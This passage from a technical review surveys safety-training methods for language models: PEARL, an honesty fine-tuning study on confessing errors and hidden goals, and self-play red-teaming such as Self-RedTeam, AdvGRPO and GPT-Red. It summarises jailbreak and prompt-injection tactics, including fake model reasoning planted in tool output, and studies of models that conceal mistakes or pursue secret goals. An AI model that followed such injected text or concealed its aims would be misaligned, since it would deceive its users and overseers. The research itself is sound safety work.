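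With equal numbers of rollouts and no warm-up, GRPO ended at 1.5% and PEARL at 0.12%, or about 12 answers compared with 1. Tripling GRPO's rollouts closed about half of its gap to PEARL. The remaining difference is the best evidence that the stored openings themselves matter. He and colleagues ran this equal-rollout comparison only on the broad-trigger organism.

GPT-4o-mini both scored these answers and supplied the training reward, so the models could have learned to score well with that judge in particular. Three other judges still ranked PEARL well ahead after the retraining. Qwen3-235B, for example, rated 0.5% of PEARL's answers as misaligned, compared with 6.5% for GRPO and 13.3% for SFT. Both RL methods used a warm-up in this comparison.

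### Why stored openings alone were not enough

Prefix-SFT shows the effect of the openings without RL. Each training example consists of one of PEARL's stored openings, cut by the same rule, followed by a fixed sentence of reconsideration and a prepared safe answer. SFT trains the model on everything after the opening, much as in the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues.

On 48 additional test questions, Prefix-SFT produced the fewest misaligned answers right after correction, at 1.2%, while PEARL with a warm-up produced 1.6%. After three more passes over the insecure code, Prefix-SFT was at 12.5% and PEARL at 2.0%. The two methods start from the same kind of half-misaligned text, so the advantage seems to come from letting the current model find its own way back. This supports on-policy training of the continuation, even when the opening is old. (Prefix-SFT is a fairly weak form of demonstration,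 though, because every example turns back with the same sentence. More varied corrections might last longer.)

PEARL achieved its durability on the broad-trigger organism with short openings of at most 40 tokens. In all the main tests, the model wrote its answer from the start, so they measure whether misbehavior returns but don't directly measure recovery from a forced opening. The tests of RECAP and Self-ReSET do measure that recovery.

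### Confessing to mistakes the model would never make

Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied honesty training in the spring of 2026 through SPAR, a mentored research programme. They expected practice on a model's own mistakes to be more useful than practice on invented ones, but they reported a negative result.

They started from self-report fine-tuning, which uses SFT to teach a model to admit errors. In each training conversation, the assistant answers a factual question, and half of these answers are wrong. The user then asks whether it lied, and the assistant either confesses or confirms that the answer was true. Li and colleagues had already found that models trained this way also disclose hidden objectives in very different situations.

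Chaurasia and colleagues changed only the source of the wrong answers. They asked GPT-4.1 each question in a multiple-choice test ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly 40–80% of the time. One training set used wrong options the model had never chosen, and another used wrong answers it had given. In the multiple-choice format, each set had 1,188 examples covering the same 594 questions.

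They call the second set on-policy. Both sets are static by the definition in the first section, because GPT-4.1 gave its answers before fine-tuning began. The experiment therefore tests whether it matters whose errors are in the data, but not how recent those errors should be.

In one test, the researchers supplied the model's answer, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The score was the rate of true confessions minus the rate of false ones. The model trained on errors that were not its own scored 48 points, while the one trained on its own errors scored 5, about the same as the untrained model. With milder instructions, both trained models confessed reliably.

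The gap was wider in a less familiar setting, where the model acted as a tutor with a secret goal, such as getting the user's email address. The version trained on foreign errors almost always admitted the goal when asked directly, and it was the only version that reliably revealed the goal under open-ended questioning.

This honesty came with a serious loss of accuracy. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, it was wrong 48% of the time after training on foreign errors and 11% after training on its own. Chaurasia and colleagues give the untrained model's error rate as essentially 0% in one place and 9% in another. If the second figure is right, training on its own errors raised the model's error rate by only about 2 points.

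They attribute the damage to the training conversations, which teach the model to give false answers as well as to confess to them. PEARL and RECAP avoid this kind of problem by leaving the supplied error out of the loss. But Chaurasia and colleagues report that self-report training doesn't work unless the model also learns to give the false answers, so that solution may not work here.

They tested two explanations for the difference in transfer. One is that a model believes its own mistakes, so training on them doesn't teach it to admit what it knows to be false. If so, mistakes that it makes only occasionally should work better than the ones it makes often. They built one set from wrong answers that the model gave 13% of the time on average, and another from answers that it gave 65% of the time. The models trained on these two sets disclosed hidden goals about equally well, and both did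 far worse than the model trained on foreign errors. This is decent evidence against a gradual effect of belief, but a foreign answer has a probability near zero, and 13% may still be too high to give the same benefit.

The results count against the other explanation, that the model learns a narrow habit of disowning its own answers. A model with that habit should reject its own wrong answers but not those from other sources, yet both models rejected 89% of the latter. The model trained on its own errors also rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other model, although its honesty transferred less well.

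The cause is therefore unknown, and all the results come from one model, mostly with one random seed. Admitting an error when asked is also easier than noticing one midway through an answer and changing course. The study is a good reason to doubt that a model always learns most from its own errors, but it is only weak evidence about recovery. Kumar and colleagues' work on mathematics instead supports training on current errors, since practice on old errors made a model worse at correcting its current ones.

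### Prompts that adapt to the model

Most of the methods so far draw their prompts from a fixed list, so they tend to miss failures that none of those prompts provoke. In *self-play*, an attacker writes new prompts for the current defender, and RL trains both.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model for both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

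1. The model receives a plain prompt and rewrites it as an attack. It disguises a harmful request, or makes a harmless one look dangerous.
2. The same model answers the rewritten prompt as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A guard model labels the prompt and the answer as harmful or harmless, and checks whether the answer is a refusal.
4. The defender scores for avoiding harm and for refusing only when it should. The attacker gets the opposite score, plus a bonus for keeping the original request's intent.
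5. RL updates the model's parameters for both roles.

Rewriting harmless prompts matters because a defender that faced only attacks could win by refusing everything.

The theory behind the method is a game in which the attacker $\pi_A$ lowers a reward $r$ and the defender $\pi_D$ raises it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A,y_D)\,]$$

Here $y_A$ is the attack and $y_D$ is the answer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. Liu and colleagues assume that a bare refusal always scores 0 and that unsafe answers score below 0. The defender could guarantee itself 0 by always refusing, so its equilibrium score is at least 0. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it and push the defender's score below 0. The defender must therefore be safe against every prompt, at least according to the reward model.

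This guarantee is much stronger than a fixed list of prompts could give, but nobody expects training to reach the equilibrium. The argument also depends on the attacker being able to find every possible prompt, but the real attacker only rewrites requests from a dataset.

One baseline in the experiments uses RL with a fixed set of attacks. Its defender also trains on its own fresh answers, so the main difference is where the prompts come from. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The chat column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's, after adjusting for length.

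| Training | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Harmful, role-play jailbreaks | Compliance, XSTest | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 21.7 | 95.6 | 36.9 |
| RL, fixed attacks | 51.4 | 12.2 | 96.8 | 22.5 |
| RL, self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 97.1 | 21.0 |
| RL, fixed attacks, plus SFT | 50.5 | 10.4 | 96.9 | 35.5 |
| RL, self-play, plus SFT | 37.2 | 10.6 | 96.3 | 38.1 |

Self-play left just over half as many harmful answers as RL on fixed attacks, without increasing refusals, but took 44–48% more time. Both kinds of RL made the model much worse at ordinary conversation, which Liu and colleagues repaired with SFT on answers written by the original model. With SFT included, self-play was still clearly safer on WildJailbreak but no safer on role-play jailbreaks. Fixed, self-written data was therefore still useful, though training on it made the model somewhat less safe.

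Self-play also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which reflects how evenly the attacks were spread, rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The classification had 35 tactics, so even the self-play attacker explored a small part of the range.

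The self-play game has only one turn, which may explain why the trained models remained vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. An automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded against 62–80% of its targets on three Qwen models, down from 76–88% before training.

### Stronger attackers and narrow attacks

Later work changes the game or the attacker. *AdvGame*, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), trains separate models as attacker and defender. It doesn't make their rewards exact opposites, on the grounds that the two have different aims. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also use separate models, but train them with a variant of GRPO called AdvGRPO. They compared defenders that all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

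| Training | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Harmful, role-play jailbreaks | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 93.6 |

AdvGame was the safest against jailbreaks but refused far more harmless prompts than AdvGRPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for the two rival methods from the AdvGame paper. The comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam, because Liu and colleagues report 96.0% compliance on XSTest for their own version of this model.

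The larger attacker produced a safer defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that starting with an untrained attacker works poorly, because the defender learns to deflect weak attacks before the attacker learns better ones. The defender then scores well on nearly every rollout, so GRPO has little variation to learn from. Without a head start for the attacker, the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1%, compared with 21.8% for the full method. But results without the head start varied by about 17 points across three runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

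Their attacker also settled on a few ways of framing requests, and two existing techniques for keeping its output varied did not prevent this. They suspect that this lack of variety explains the defender's weakness against role-play jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker can therefore have the same problem as on-policy data in general, because it repeats what already works and stops trying anything else.

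In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI applied the idea on a much larger scale, training an attacker with about as much compute as it uses for the RL stage of a major model. Most of the work concerns *prompt injection*, in which a web page, email or file contains instructions meant to take over an AI agent. In smaller controlled runs, defenders became more robust when the attacker trained alongside them than when it was fixed. With just one defender, the attacker often used only a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained the full version against many different defenders.

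Wallace and colleagues then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks. They kept the stronger half for testing, along with some datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these held-out tests. In a separate exercise with new scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. These results are strong, but a new production model differs from its predecessors in many other ways. GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks for harmful requests than on prompt injection.

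One kind of attack that GPT-Red found is relevant to forced states because it lets an attacker force something close to a prefix without controlling the model's output. The attack places text that imitates the model's own reasoning in a tool's output, and the model continues from it as if it had written the text itself. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks in one test, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

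### Mixing fresh and stored text

Self-play can keep its failures too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, add a pool of prompts that defeated the defender. The method replays a stored prompt $i$ according to the priority

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the defender's latest score on the prompt, $n_i$ is how often the method has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool, and $c$ sets the weight on rarely replayed prompts. Once the defender does well enough on a prompt, it leaves the pool. Replay lowered the average success rate of six kinds of attack from 5.1% to 2.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 6.5% to 5.3% on a Mistral model. The defender always writes a new answer from the beginning, so this method stores prompts, while PEARL stores prefixes.

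PEARL, RECAP and Self-ReSET all train from a mixture of starting points, roughly

$$(1-\lambda)\,d_\theta(s)+\lambda\,\mu(s)$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of stored openings and $\lambda$ is their share. In PEARL, $\lambda$ is about two thirds. Because $\mu$ doesn't depend on the current model, bad openings stay in training after the model has stopped writing them. This is a good answer to the problem of rarely visited states, and PEARL's durability suggests that it works.

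The formula doesn't specify whose errors $\mu$ should contain, and the safety experiments haven't settled the question. If the honesty result also holds for safety, training on openings the model didn't write might teach it a more general kind of recovery, and masking those openings should prevent the rise in factual errors.

Mixing prefixes adds no new prompts, because every stored prefix belongs to a prompt on the developer's list. PEARL can also store only failures that its starting model produces and its judge detects. Replaying old attacks doesn't remove these limits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of their attacks depends on the initial list of harmful goals and on what the base model can generate.
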